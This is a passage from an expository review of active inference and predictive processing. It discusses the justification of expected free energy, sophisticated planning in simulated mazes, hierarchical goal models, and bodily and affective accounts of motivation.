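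Defenders of *G* have several other ways to ground it, some of which predate the objection. Parr and Friston proposed that the agent treat future observations as hidden states that will eventually be revealed. A single generalised free energy then covers past and future, and the agent no longer needs a special belief that it will choose good policies. Its preferences enter the model directly and bias its expectations towards what it wants. Parr and Friston give the example that we would have no reason to shop for ingredients if we didn't believe we would end up eating dinner. This brings back some of the optimism that the planning approach seemed to have removed. The theory limits that optimism by penalising the distortion in the agent's expectations, which favours policies that would lead to the preferred outcome anyway, given what the agent believes about how the world works.

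*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) starts instead from physics. It considers a system that tends to settle into a characteristic range of states, and uses the distribution it settles into in place of *C*. Under that definition, *G* is greater than the system's surprise until the system has settled, so a self-organising system behaves roughly as if it were minimising *G*. But "preferred" then means only "typical of this system in the long run", which is quite different from what people usually mean by wanting something.

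Champion and colleagues discuss a later argument from physics, which Friston and others published in 2023. It shows that the various formulas for *G* coincide in systems with almost no random fluctuation, whose observations reveal their states nearly perfectly. Such systems have hardly any ambiguity, so the ambiguity term has almost no effect. Friston and his co-authors keep the term in applications so that agents will seek out clear situations. But the derivation doesn't cover noisy cases, where an agent most needs a reason to reduce uncertainty.

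For those cases, Champion and colleagues find a trade-off between attaching preferences to states and attaching them to observations. Attaching them to states gives a version of *G* that is justified by the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states, but the information formula no longer follows from it. Attaching them to observations lets modellers recover all the usual formulas, including the state version as an upper bound, but nobody has rigorously justified the starting point.

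Preferences over observations cannot always be converted into preferences over states. In one example, an agent sees an observation 60 per cent of the time in one state and 40 per cent of the time in the other, but prefers to see it 80 per cent of the time. Solving for the preferred probabilities of the two states gives 2 and −1, which are not valid probabilities. No mixture of the two states could produce the observation more than 60 per cent of the time, so no preference over states matches the agent's preference. The agent can still plan well using preferences over observations alone. The mismatch causes problems when a modeller wants both kinds of preference or treats their formulas as interchangeable.

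The most recent reply treats planning as ordinary inference. In 2025 Bert de Vries and colleagues showed that minimising *G* is equivalent, apart from a term for complexity, to minimising ordinary free energy in a model with added components, which they call epistemic priors. These priors make a plan more probable if it keeps many states within reach, avoids ambiguous observations or helps the agent learn about its world. The result answers the complaint that planning requires a separate kind of calculation. It does less to explain why an agent should be curious, because the theorists chose the priors to reproduce *G*, and the priors depend on the agent's current beliefs. Waldeck (2026) acknowledges in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* that *G* is not a free energy relative to any fixed model.

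The information term need not be described as curiosity. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, suggest that it can also represent the cost of processing information for an agent with limited resources.

Millidge and colleagues seem to be right that minimising free energy doesn't by itself make an agent seek information. An agent that minimises *G* seeks information because someone included information gain in its score, much as designers of reinforcement learning systems add a bonus for exploring. That may not make *G* any worse as a description of how people and animals balance goals against uncertainty.

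### Plans that wait for evidence

Scoring policies as fixed sequences of actions creates a separate weakness. Suppose there is coffee in one of two cupboards, each equally likely, and a note upstairs says which. The sensible plan is to read the note and then open the cupboard it names, but the agent cannot score this plan because the second action depends on what the note says. It can only score "read the note, then open the left cupboard" and "read the note, then open the right cupboard". Under each, the probability of coffee is 0.5, so with the original preferences the last step scores 0.511, the same as opening a cupboard at random. The last step of the sensible plan would score 0.105.

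The agent might still go upstairs because the note offers information, and after reading it, the agent could plan again and find the coffee. But it would go only out of curiosity, because it calculates that the trip won't improve its chances of getting coffee. If the stairs were steep enough, it would stay where it was.

"Sophisticated" inference, which Friston and colleagues introduced in 2021, repairs this. The agent imagines taking an action, considers each observation that might follow, works out what it would then believe, and asks which action would be best from there. It repeats the process up to its planning horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. When states are observed, the score of an action becomes

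$$G(a_t|s_t) = D_{KL}[q(s_{t+1}|a_t,s_t)\,\|\,C(s_{t+1})] + E[G(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1})]$$

where the agent chooses each later action to minimise *G* in the state it has reached by then. The second term gives the agent credit now for choices that it will make once it knows more.

Da Costa and colleagues judge both kinds of planning by Bellman optimality, which requires an agent to act so that its expected total reward is as high as possible from every state and at every time. The classic way to meet this standard is backward induction, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used in a 1913 proof about chess. The planner starts from the last decision, finds the best action for every possible situation, and works back to the present. For example, someone who wants to be at the grocery store works out that she has to drive there, and therefore that she should put her shoes on.

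Fixed-sequence planning instead evaluates a first action by adding up exp(−*G*) over every sequence that begins with it, including sequences the agent would abandon once it saw where it had landed. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, with extremely sharp preferences, this scheme is optimal when the agent plans one step ahead but is not guaranteed to be optimal for longer plans. Under the same condition, the sophisticated scheme coincides with backward induction and is optimal over any finite horizon. They extend these results to agents that have to infer the state from observations. The proofs assume that the agent already knows how its world works and which states are rewarding.

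Looking ahead takes a lot of computation in either scheme. With four possible actions and ten steps, there are more than a million sequences, and considering the different observations that could follow each action adds to the work. Da Costa and colleagues describe some shortcuts, such as dropping a sequence as soon as its running score rises well above the best one found so far. In *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016), the simulated agent also acquires habits by observing its own goal-directed behaviour.

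Sophisticated inference searches a tree of possible futures and lets later actions depend on earlier results, and it was unclear which of these gave it its advantage. Nuijten and de Vries tested this in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (July 2026), using a simulated maze with five places in a ring and the goal at one of two of them. The agent can visit a cue that reveals the goal's location, but it then returns to a random place on the ring, so its next move has to depend on both where it lands and what it has learned. A knob controls how reliable its moves are. At the highest setting every move succeeds, and at lower settings the agent may fall into a safe place that it cannot leave. The reward is 1 for ending at the goal with the knob at its highest setting, −1 for ending elsewhere on the ring at that setting, and 0.33 for ending in the safe place.

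Six planners each ran for 100 episodes. They differed in whether they assigned value to information and whether they allowed later actions to depend on future states.

| Planner | Values information | Later actions can depend on states | Visited the cue | Reached the goal for full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | No | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Preferences only, with a correction for chance | No | Yes | 0% | 44% |
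| *G* over fixed sequences | Yes | No | 55% | 12% |
| Epistemic priors, actions independent of states | Yes | No | 100% | 1% |
| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |
| Epistemic priors, actions and states inferred together | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |

The planner that used only preferences always ended in the safe place. With the correction for chance, which stops a planner from treating luck as something it can control, the agent aimed for the goal but never consulted the cue, and it was right about half the time.

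The planner that scored 1 per cent used the same epistemic priors as the most successful one and visited the cue in every episode, but it could not represent a plan such as "go left if I land here and right if I land there". Replanning after every observation did not solve the problem, because each new plan had the same restriction. Sophisticated inference and the unrestricted version of epistemic priors did about equally well, although only sophisticated inference searches a tree. Nuijten and de Vries conclude that the advantage comes from combining a reason to seek information with plans that can respond to it. They designed the maze to make both necessary, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how often everyday tasks require both.

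Waldeck extended epistemic priors in October 2026 to agents that don't yet know the tables *A* and *B*. The usual shortcut for learning these tables treats the agent's beliefs about them as independent of the observations it imagines while planning. The agent then expects to learn nothing from those observations, so the score no longer includes a reward for exploring. Waldeck instead gives each imagined step its own copy of the agent's current beliefs about the tables, so the agent can estimate what it would learn from that step without treating an imagined observation as a real one. In two simulated grid worlds where an agent had to learn how the world worked to find the safe route, this planner reached the goal in every episode. Planners that updated their beliefs in the same way but gave no value to learning either stopped improving or took the risky route. The agent learned what its observations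 meant and what its actions did, but Waldeck supplied its preferences.

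## Integration across levels and anticipation over time

The simulated planners predicted where each move in the maze would take them, but only at a single level of description. A person going out for a meal has to decide whether to go to a restaurant, whether to order dessert, and how to move her hand towards the spoon. These decisions are at different levels, and each affects the others. To explain this, predictive processing has to combine prediction between levels with prediction over time. The two are easy to confuse because writers in this literature call both "prediction".

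### What is happening and what will happen

Vertical integration is the exchange of predictions and errors between higher and lower levels of one system. Horizontal anticipation is the prediction of later states from earlier ones at the same level. These labels are not standard. *Predictive Coding with Neural Transmission Delays* (Hogendoorn and Burkitt, 2019) distinguishes "hierarchical" from "temporal" prediction, and much of the literature on active inference uses the terms hierarchical depth and temporal depth. Neuroscientists also use "horizontal" to describe connections between neurons within one area of the cortex.

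A system can predict across levels without predicting over time, and the reverse is also possible. Rao and Ballard's model of the visual cortex predicts only across levels. When it receives a photograph, its levels exchange predictions and errors until they settle, but it never predicts what will happen next. Hogendoorn and Burkitt call the word "prediction" "somewhat unfortunate" here because the model only estimates what is happening now.

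Some cells early in the visual pathway respond mainly to changes in their input. This amounts to predicting that the input will stay the same, and it requires no higher level. A planning agent uses its table *B* to make richer forecasts of the same kind, over time within a single level. *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing*, a review of research on the sensory cortex, likewise lists adaptation to a stimulus and hierarchical processing as separate mechanisms.

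Although the two kinds of prediction are distinct, Hogendoorn and Burkitt argue that the brain has to combine them whenever something is moving, because nerve signals take time to travel. Suppose a ball crosses the visual field at 10 degrees per second, and a signal takes 50 milliseconds to travel between two levels. A prediction reaches the lower level 100 milliseconds after the input that prompted it, by which time the ball has moved one degree. The classical model would therefore produce large errors even for smooth, predictable motion, but brain recordings do not generally show them.

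One remedy is for the higher level to predict where the ball will be when its message arrives. Hogendoorn and Burkitt prefer a version in which signals travelling in both directions compensate for their delay, so that every level represents the ball in the same place at the same moment. They cite the flash-lag effect as evidence. When a stationary bar flashes level with a moving one, people see the flashed bar lagging behind, as they would if the brain had already shifted the moving bar forward.

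Prediction across levels and prediction over time tend to go together because higher levels usually track slower processes. "I am dining in a restaurant" may stay true for two hours, while the position of a fork changes from second to second. Anyone who knows the slow fact can predict a series of fast ones, so predictions from higher levels are often also about the future. This may be why *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes top-down processing in general as "attempts to predict future sensory input". *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* reports activity in the visual cortex that seems to represent places people expect to reach, but carefully distinguishes this from predictive coding, which concerns current states.

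### Predictions from the side and from below

Some predictions link neither different levels nor different times. Butz (2016), in *Toward a Unified Sub-symbolic Computational Theory of Cognition*, proposes three basic types of predictive encoding. Top-down encodings predict details from something more abstract, as when recognising a face leads us to expect eyes and a mouth. Temporal encodings predict how things change when forces act on them, including forces from our own muscles. Spatial encodings map one frame of reference onto another. When someone types, the sight of a key predicts where a finger should feel it. This prediction links two senses at the same level of the hierarchy and at the same moment. In *Which Structures Are Out There?*, Butz adds that temporal encodings predict changes in the other two types. For example, we can anticipate that a cup will soon be somewhere else or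 empty.

Butz combines these encodings into event schemata, which specify what must be true for an event to begin, what happens while it lasts, and what marks its end. To reach for an apple, a person needs a free arm and an apple within arm's length. During the reach, the gap between hand and apple shrinks. The event ends when they touch, and the hand can then grasp the apple. A hungry person can follow such a chain of events backwards. If no food is within reach, she first has to find some and bring it closer.

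Chains that recur often can also become units at a higher level. An infant's suckling, swallowing and feeling of warmth in the stomach may in time become a single encoding of "eating" that predicts the whole series. Butz thinks this kind of learning needs built-in biases towards dividing experience into events, and leaves deriving the mechanism from free energy to later work.

Teufel and Fletcher (2020), in *Forms of prediction in the nervous system*, argue that not all of the brain's predictions come from higher levels of the processing hierarchy. They distinguish expectations, which depend on context and travel down the hierarchy, from constraints, which apply in every context and are part of the structure that carries signals up. A walker in a forest expects woodland birds more than wading birds, and this expectation helps her make out a shape in the branches. An example of a constraint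 is that the primary visual cortex has more neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal edges, which are more common in natural scenes than slanting ones. This imbalance biases perception towards those orientations without any signal from a higher area. Teufel and Fletcher compare a constraint to the shape of a boat's hull, and an expectation to the steersman's adjustments for wind and tide.

Teufel and Fletcher suggest that our assumption that light comes from above is a constraint. People who train with a shifted light source start to judge shapes differently in the laboratory, but the change does not carry over to other settings. Teufel and Fletcher infer that the training adds a new expectation and leaves the old constraint unchanged. Chickens seem unable to learn the new expectation.

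Teufel and Fletcher's example concerns perception, but it also bears on motivation. The assumption that light comes from above resists revision at least as well as any optimistic prior, yet people don't move lamps to make it true. When light does come from below, they misjudge shapes and may see a dent as a bump. The model has absorbed the error by changing its prediction about shape instead. A prediction that resists revision therefore drives action only if it is also connected to movement in the right way, which is presumably why Clark appeals to a desire's place among other predictions as well as to its precision.

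### A hierarchy of goals

In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018) combine the vertical and horizontal dimensions in a theory of how people pursue goals. A control stream determines how to reach a goal, and a motivational stream determines which goals are worth reaching. Both streams have three levels. They illustrate the theory with a diner deciding whether to have dessert.

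| Level | Control: how to get dessert | Motivation: what is worth getting |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate situation | The cake on the trolley is close enough to grab | Hunger makes food attractive |
| General rules | In a restaurant, customers ask a waiter | "I'm on a diet" favours an apple over cake |
| Particular occasion | Today is buffet day, so there is no need to ask | "It's my birthday" favours cake after all |

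The two streams are largely independent. If the diner learns that it is buffet day, she changes her mind about how to get the cake but not about whether she wants it. Remembering her birthday has the opposite effect. Conflicts can arise within a level, as between hunger and thirst, or between levels, as between hunger and the diet.

Each level of the control stream is a planner like those in the maze. It has its own hidden states, its own table *B* for predicting how they will change, and its own policies, which it scores by expected free energy. The level above sets where its sequence starts and which states it prefers to follow. One state at the higher level lasts through many changes at the lower one. While the middle level represents "dining in a restaurant", for example, it passes down a series of preferred events, such as reading the menu and calling the waiter, and the lowest level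 selects the movements that bring each event about. The lowest level also sends information about its progress back up, so that the middle level can revise the plan if, say, the waiter never comes.

This arrangement partly explains where an agent's preferences come from. The modeller had to supply a single-level planner's preferences directly, whereas here a goal at one level sets the preferences of the level below. The goals of the highest level remain unexplained, because no level above sets them.

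The motivational stream affects behaviour by setting the precision of the goals that the control stream passes down. Pezzulo and colleagues compare this to attention, except that it selects among intentions rather than sensations. If the motivational stream favours the diet, preferences about taste lose precision, while preferences about outcomes that confirm the diet, such as having chosen the healthy option, gain precision.

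A simplified calculation shows how a change in precision can change which food a diner is more likely to choose. Suppose her hunger favours cake over an apple by 3 to 1, and her diet favours the apple by 4 to 1. If both have a precision of 1, the odds of cake to apple are 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent that she chooses the cake. Now she remembers that it is her birthday, and the precision of the diet falls to a quarter. Because precision multiplies the logarithm of the odds, the diet now favours the apple by only about 1.4 to 1. The probability that she chooses the cake rises to about 68 per cent, although she is no hungrier and still believes that she is on a diet.

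Pezzulo and colleagues use precision to explain several features of motivation. Progress towards a goal makes success seem more likely, which raises the precision of the policy leading there. This could explain why a task that was hard to start becomes hard to abandon, even when the reward is small. If long practice gives too much precision to a low level, higher levels have little effect on it, and a person may continue a habit after its outcome has lost its value. Using the higher levels also makes the model more complex, so someone who only has to eat what is on her plate may do better without them.

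It is less clear whether the theory eliminates desire. Pezzulo and colleagues say that active inference needs no separate representation of value, because an outcome's value is just its prior probability. Yet they also say that the brain has a separate motivational stream for inferring which outcomes are valuable, and they link it to different brain areas from those that handle control. They list how their scheme relates to the ordinary distinction between belief and desire as an open question. A Humean could accept most of the architecture and say that the motivational stream contains the desires.

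### The waiting game

Pezzulo and colleagues' simulation has only one level. In their waiting game, a player starts with a low offer and has 16 trials to accept it or hold out for a better one. Each time the player waits, the offer will probably stay the same, but it has a small chance of becoming a high offer and a small chance of disappearing. The player prefers to end the game having accepted an offer, especially a high one.

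Looking ahead changes what the player should do. Suppose, for illustration, that on each trial the offer has a 6 per cent chance of improving and a 2 per cent chance of disappearing. A player who considers only one trial has reason to accept, because waiting almost certainly secures nothing on that trial. Over 15 trials, however, the offer has a slightly better than even chance of improving and less than a one in five chance of disappearing. Otherwise, the low offer is still available at the end.

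Pezzulo and colleagues show two simulated runs. In one, the agent waited until the high offer arrived and accepted it at the tenth choice. In the other, the offer disappeared at the fifth choice. They use the precision of the agent's policies to simulate the activity of dopamine neurons. This precision rose when the preferred outcome came within reach and fell when it was lost.

They compare accepting the low offer to grabbing the cake, and they compare waiting to calling the waiter, which implies that a higher goal holds back a lower impulse. But the simulated agent has no higher goal. It holds back only because it compares longer sequences of actions, so the game does not test the hierarchy, but it is evidence that horizontal anticipation can restrain an impulse by itself.

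### Distant goals and the next step

A goal hierarchy works well if the higher level can specify what the lower one should do. Basso (2013), in *Planning, prospective memory, and decision-making*, objects that it often cannot. Basso criticises an account of planning, previously endorsed by Clark, in which we imagine the goal as already achieved and infer the steps that lead there. Basso argues that this suits only well-defined tasks, and that people more often begin with a blurred image of what they want and refine it as they act. In experiments where participants planned a route through many points, they changed their strategy partway through, and the best performers were flexible about their initial strategy.

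Basso also points out that people often form a plan long before they can carry it out. Someone who intends to buy stamps when the post office opens has to do other things in the meantime, ignore occasions that merely resemble the right one, and interrupt what she is doing at the right moment. If every partial match with the plan strengthened the tendency to act, she would keep acting too soon. The waiting game addresses a small part of this objection, since its agent withholds an action until conditions change. But the agent has nothing else to do while it waits and no misleading cues to resist.

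Burr (2017), in *Embodied Decisions and the Predictive Brain*, illustrates the problem with the example of going for a run. After deciding to run, a person has to put on her trainers, fill a water bottle and lock the door. None of these steps is specific to running, since she also fills the bottle when she is thirsty and locks the door whenever she goes out. The goal of going for a run therefore does not by itself determine which of the many available actions should come next.

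Burr replies that the brain does not have to determine this alone. The body rules out most movements and makes others effortful. People estimate the effort of a reach very quickly, and when two reaches earn the same reward they tend to choose the easier one. Hunger, thirst and other feelings make some opportunities stand out, and urgency reduces the evidence a person needs before acting. The surroundings also help determine what a person does, and one early action can constrain many later ones. For example, a traveller who has paid for a flight to Tokyo has a strong reason to pack and go to the airport.

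An action already under way can also influence the decision. Burr describes a lion choosing between two gazelles. Each step towards one makes the other harder to catch, so the lion's movement gradually settles the choice. Lepora and Pezzulo modelled such decisions in 2015 by letting information about the current movement feed back into the choice. In simulated choices between two options, their model was faster and more accurate than both a model that decided before moving and one that prepared the movement while deciding. It also fitted human behaviour well.

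Burr's reply is more convincing for some goals than for others. House buyers can let banks and solicitors tell them much of what to do next, and a runner who is already dressed and outside has little reason to turn back. But the feel of a bottle and the layout of a kitchen are not enough to make someone fill the bottle for a run instead of putting the kettle on. To do that, the runner has to know how runs usually go. Burr accepts that bodily and emotional constraints cannot account for how people reach all their distant goals.

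### Learning an order of goals and reusing it

A recent simulation shows how an agent might acquire such knowledge and apply it in new situations. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns a schema, an abstract pattern that many situations share. They took the task from an experiment in which rodents collected rewards at four places in a maze, in the repeating order A, B, C, D. The places changed between blocks of trials, but the cycle stayed the same. Experienced animals that had just found D in a new layout headed quickly for A, which suggests that they had learned the cycle separately from the places.

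The simulated agent has two levels. The lower one represents 105 locations in the maze and plans how to move between them. The researchers trained it beforehand, because the animals had also known the maze before they learned the task. The higher level represents the order of the goals. A table, which the researchers call a grounding likelihood, connects the two levels by giving the probability that each abstract goal corresponds to each location. When the higher level selects B as the next goal, the table turns B into a preference for a particular place, and the lower level plans a route there. In a new layout, the agent has to learn only the table.

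The researchers tested the agent on 40 layouts, with 10,000 steps in each. One version learned the cycle in advance from 50,000 random steps in the first layout and quickly reached near-optimal performance in the other 39. Another version learned the cycle during the task and did about as well. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that had the same lower level but stored each layout's sequence of places separately. One was trained on 20 layouts and performed poorly on the rest. Another was trained on all 40 and matched the schema agents on average, but failed to settle on a solution in three layouts, probably because it confused them with others.

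All of these agents had two levels and could plan ahead, so neither hierarchy nor anticipation explains the difference. The schema agents had an advantage because they stored the order of the goals separately from their locations. This answers part of Basso's objection, since a goal such as "go to B" can be vague about the place and still guide action once the agent has worked out where B is.

A harder version of the task placed the second and fourth goals at the same location, so the order became A, B, C, B. An agent at B had to remember whether it came from A or C. Schema agents that could represent B as two different states came close to optimal performance, while those with a single state for B struggled. In a further test, some layouts recurred and the agent could keep several tables. It started a new table when its observations fitted none of the existing ones, and reused an old one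 when it recognised a layout. It learned faster than an agent that had to relearn its table each time.

The researchers also compared the agent's internal states with recordings from the rodents' medial frontal cortex. Many neurons there track how far an animal has progressed towards its next goal, whichever goal that is, and the agent's estimate of its distance from the goal rises and falls in a similar way. The match is only qualitative. It is also incomplete, because the agent represents each of the four goals the same way in every layout, but the researchers found no neurons that did so.

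The agent can hold only one schema, so it could not extend its cycle to a fifth goal or choose between two different routines. It also has no counterpart to the motivational stream of 2018. It always pursues the next reward in the cycle and never has to decide, as the diner does, whether it should want that reward.

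## Bodily needs and feeling as the source of motivation

The simulated agents described so far got their highest goals from their designers. Living things have no designer to set their preferences, but their bodies stop working outside certain limits. Many predictive processing theorists therefore think that motivation begins with keeping the body within those limits, and that other goals develop from this one.

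The best argument for the predictive processing account is that a creature can get from reflexes to planning in small steps. If each step only extends the creature's generative model, desire never has to be added as something separate. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, trace these steps through the forms of animal learning. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, illustrate them with three imaginary organisms.

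### From reflexes to imagined futures

Homeostasis is the correction of deviations in the body's internal state. For example, people sweat when they overheat and shiver when they are cold. In predictive processing, these reflexes reduce prediction errors about temperature, much as spinal reflexes reduce prediction errors about the position of an arm.

Reflexes cannot supply food, so some deviations require action on the outside world. Corcoran and colleagues' simplest organism, loosely modelled on the bacterium *E. coli*, expects nutrient molecules to occupy its receptors. It keeps swimming in the same direction if the prediction error has shrunk since the last sample, and turns at random and sets off again if the error has grown. On average this carries it towards food. But it remembers nothing before the last sample, so a chance dip in the nutrients it detects can send it out of a rich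 patch.

They also consider a creature that adjusts only itself. As food runs out, it keeps slowing its metabolism until it starves. The same would happen to a hungry animal that stopped predicting that it was fed.

The second organism has an internal clock and an extra level that tracks slower changes. Suppose the fluid it lives in thickens on cold nights, so swimming takes more energy. At first the organism treats the extra effort as a sign of a poor patch and turns more often. Eventually it links the effort to a phase of its clock and begins to shut down processes that use a lot of energy before night falls. This is allostasis, which means regulating the body before a need arises instead of after a deviation. The organism keeps to its schedule even on an unusually cold morning, because its prediction is precise enough to outweigh what it senses. Jet-lagged travellers have a similar problem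 until their internal clocks adjust.

Allostasis can also change which bodily states the reflexes maintain. Corcoran and colleagues adopt a proposal by Stephan and co-workers in which higher levels of the brain set both the average and the precision of the body's expected states. Blood pressure and temperature rise and fall over the day because these expectations change. When an animal notices a predator, its heart races although nothing is wrong inside its body yet, because a deviation now can prevent a much worse one later. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* gives the example of strong sunlight, which heats the body at once but dehydrates it only later, so an animal that can predict dehydration can act before it happens.

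Eating involves a longer delay, because a meal may not change blood glucose for minutes or even hours, which is too late to guide the movements of eating. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that animals solve this problem by learning which sensations lead to which bodily changes. Once an animal has learned that a burger in the mouth predicts more glucose later, it can use errors it can correct quickly, such as the absence of a burger, as substitutes for the glucose error.

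Predictive processing explains the familiar kinds of learning step by step. The taste of food makes an animal salivate. A bell that regularly comes before food begins to predict the taste, and so causes salivation too. If moving a paw rings the bell, the model can include the movement, and predicting how the movement feels causes the animal to make it. At the highest level, a cue such as a restaurant sign indicates when the whole sequence is worth starting. On this account, hunger includes both a reading of low blood sugar and the belief that acting in a certain way will prevent it.

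Corcoran and colleagues' third organism can compare imagined futures by their expected free energy. Suppose sunlight dries up food patches. The organism can work out what would happen if it turned at random in a sunny world or a shady one, and judge which world is more like its own. It may then stay in the shade while the food there thins out, and risk a turn only when food is very scarce. It can also act just to find out which world it is in. An agent of this kind might shop and cook even though ordering a meal would end its hunger sooner, because it expects cooking to be better for its health, finances or social life.

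Corcoran and colleagues reserve the word "cognition" for this third kind of organism but do not present the three kinds as a ranking of species. Real bacteria are more capable than the first kind. Van de Cruys reports in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind* that when a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the bacterium responds to the warmth by turning down genes for using oxygen, which is scarce in the gut.

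The sequence makes it plausible that planning developed out of regulation, but something new may also have emerged along the way. A better model of the consequences of cooking does not explain why the cook cares about money and company as well as food.

### Why bodily errors take priority

In *The body as first prior*, Allen and Tsakiris introduced the term "first priors" for expectations about the internal conditions that a body has to maintain to stay alive. The standard example is a core temperature between about 36.5 and 37.5°C. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, core temperature is so stable that the brain can predict it very reliably and therefore automatically assigns high precision to any deviation.

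Suppose, for illustration, that core temperature has a standard deviation of 0.25 degrees and the temperature of the surrounding air has one of 5 degrees. The two precisions are then 16 and 0.04, so a one-degree surprise inside the body counts 400 times as much as a one-degree surprise in the air. The bodily surprise would dominate what a person does and affect how she perceives her surroundings. But some bodily expectations are less strict. Corcoran and colleagues suggest that the brain holds core temperature and blood acidity to narrower ranges than heart rate or blood pressure.

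First priors could explain why the prediction of being fed should be more precise than the prediction of bread in the cupboard. They also provide some of the precise predictions that Clark's account of desire relies on.

A hungry person revises some of her predictions. *Interoceptive inference, emotion, and predictive selfhood* lists three ways to reduce prediction errors about the body: updating the model, which changes what the person feels; triggering internal reflexes; and changing the outside world through behaviour. When her blood sugar falls, she may do all three. She stops estimating that she is well fed but keeps the prior that acts as a target for her behaviour.

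This explanation of precision is partly circular. Core temperature varies little because the body defends it, so its low variance cannot fully explain why the body defends it. Natural selection could have started the process by building in the high precision, but then the precision reflects how much temperature matters to survival and is not just an estimate of reliability. Long-term hunger raises the same issue. A person who has been underfed for months has plenty of evidence that her body is not reliably fed. If her brain learned its precision from that evidence, she should care less and less about food, but presumably she does not.

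### Whether the body has set points

Temperature may also be an unusually favourable example. Physiologists traditionally explain homeostasis by set points, target values that the body defends much as a thermostat does. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* argues against set points for blood calcium and glucose, and *Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point* argues against one for haemoglobin. The second paper describes an alternative, the balance point, which is the level at which the processes raising and lowering a quantity cancel out. The water in a leaky bath with the tap running settles at such a level, although nothing in the bath represents it.

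Researchers also disagree about whether and how the body controls its weight. In *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018) compare a set-point model, a model in which weight settles without feedback control, and a model in which weight varies freely between two limits. They find no consistent evidence in large observational studies that the body controls its weight. If it does, culture and the food supply may override that control.

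One reply is that the targets change. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction* gives the example of fever, in which immune signals raise the temperature the body maintains. *How should we teach homeostasis?* keeps the idea of a set point but says that the stable feature is a regular oscillation around it. Active inference can accommodate both, because a first prior is a distribution whose average and spread can change.

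That reply rebuts the charge that set points are too rigid, but not the balance-point view. If glucose settles at a balance point, like water in a bath, the body has no expectation about glucose that could be violated, and glucose is a common example in this literature. A theorist can still describe the body as if it had such an expectation, but could describe a birch tree the same way. The model with two limits suits first priors better, since errors would arise only near the limits. It also implies that much everyday eating, prompted by the time of day or the smell of bread, does not begin with a bodily error.

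### Habits, skills and affect

Kiverstein and colleagues see two gaps in the bodily account. Many human motives have little to do with biological needs or even conflict with them. Precision also has to change quickly from one situation to the next, and inherited priorities alone do not explain how it does.

They fill the first gap by widening the class of first priors. In their view, a living thing maintains its organisation, and a person's organisation includes her habits and skills as well as her organs. She keeps returning to a few of the states she could be in, such as drinking coffee in the morning and going to work. She expects to go on living this way, and an interruption counts as a deviation from that expectation. These expectations can change, as when someone gives up coffee or forgets a language. Van de Cruys similarly holds that organisms preserve their way of life as well as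 their lives, and observes that people seem to feel bad when they miss a habit, even one that gives them little pleasure.

They fill the second gap with affect, which has two dimensions: arousal, or how tense and energetic a person feels, and valence, or how good or bad she feels. They adopt Solms's idea that arousal responds to changes in expected uncertainty, so a faster heartbeat can lead the brain to adjust how much weight it gives its predictions. They also adopt the idea, from Hesp and colleagues, that valence reflects confidence in one's current model of action. A person feels good and keeps relying on her plans when they are working, but feels bad and falls back on habit when they are failing.

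Affect then makes some opportunities stand out. When someone gets into a lift and stands too close, we step back because we anticipate discomfort. Kiverstein and colleagues' ecological-enactive account draws on ecological psychology and the study of lived experience. It treats desire as a continuing tendency to improve one's "grip" on a situation, as when a gallery visitor moves until she can see a painting properly. Desire in this sense need not involve representing a wanted outcome, whereas Clark treats desires as representations of that kind, as do Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer.

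Smith and co-workers explain a strong desire for ice cream as a large mismatch between the present and a preferred future. Kiverstein and colleagues ask why a large mismatch should move anyone to act. A person could presumably have such a mismatch and do nothing, unless eating ice cream mattered to her. They also ask Clark why precise predictions should move anyone to act.

The question also applies to their own account, since a feeling could leave a person unmoved too, unless it already includes a readiness to act. They do build this readiness into arousal, but then they are explaining desire by a state that already has desire's most important property. If affect is instead just what precise errors from first priors produce, it adds little to Clark's view. Clark can also answer the question for bodily movement, since a precise prediction moves the arm by driving a reflex.

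Affect is more useful for explaining how priorities change with circumstances. Even there, it might change what the agent prefers instead of how much it trusts its signals. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) separated these two mechanisms in a simulated forager and found that they had different effects.

### Feeling as the rate of progress

In Van de Cruys's more exact theory of valence, a falling prediction error feels good and a rising one feels bad, whatever the error's size. This would explain why food is more rewarding to someone who is very hungry, since eating then removes a larger error.

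People reduce errors all the time without feeling much, for instance when they walk down a street. Van de Cruys therefore adopts a refinement that Carver and Scheier proposed in 1990, which compares the actual rate of progress with the expected one. In symbols, valence depends on

$$-\frac{dE}{dt} - r$$

where *E* is the prediction error and *r* is the rate at which the agent expected it to fall. Imagine a hungry woman who is twentieth in a queue for lunch and expects to move up two places a minute. If she moves up three, she is pleased, although she is still hungry and far from the counter. If she moves up one, she is annoyed, although she is getting closer. *Mastering uncertainty* uses the same idea to explain the enjoyment of video games. It could also explain why some successful people are often unhappy, if they expect to progress even faster than they do.

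On this theory, feelings can arise from any prediction error, including one about a puzzle. Van de Cruys explicitly denies that emotion originates in perceiving the body. The theory can therefore explain more motives than bodily need can, but it gives up part of the claim that motivation starts from the body.

The evidence is mixed. Van de Cruys cites an experiment with conflicting stimuli, such as a colour word printed in a different colour. People found these unpleasant, but responded more positively after resolving them than after handling stimuli without conflict. Gambling is harder to explain. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that people become happier after winning more than they predicted, which is itself a prediction error. A defender can reply that the win reduces some other error, perhaps relative to an expectation of being well off, but the theory then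 has to specify beforehand which errors count.

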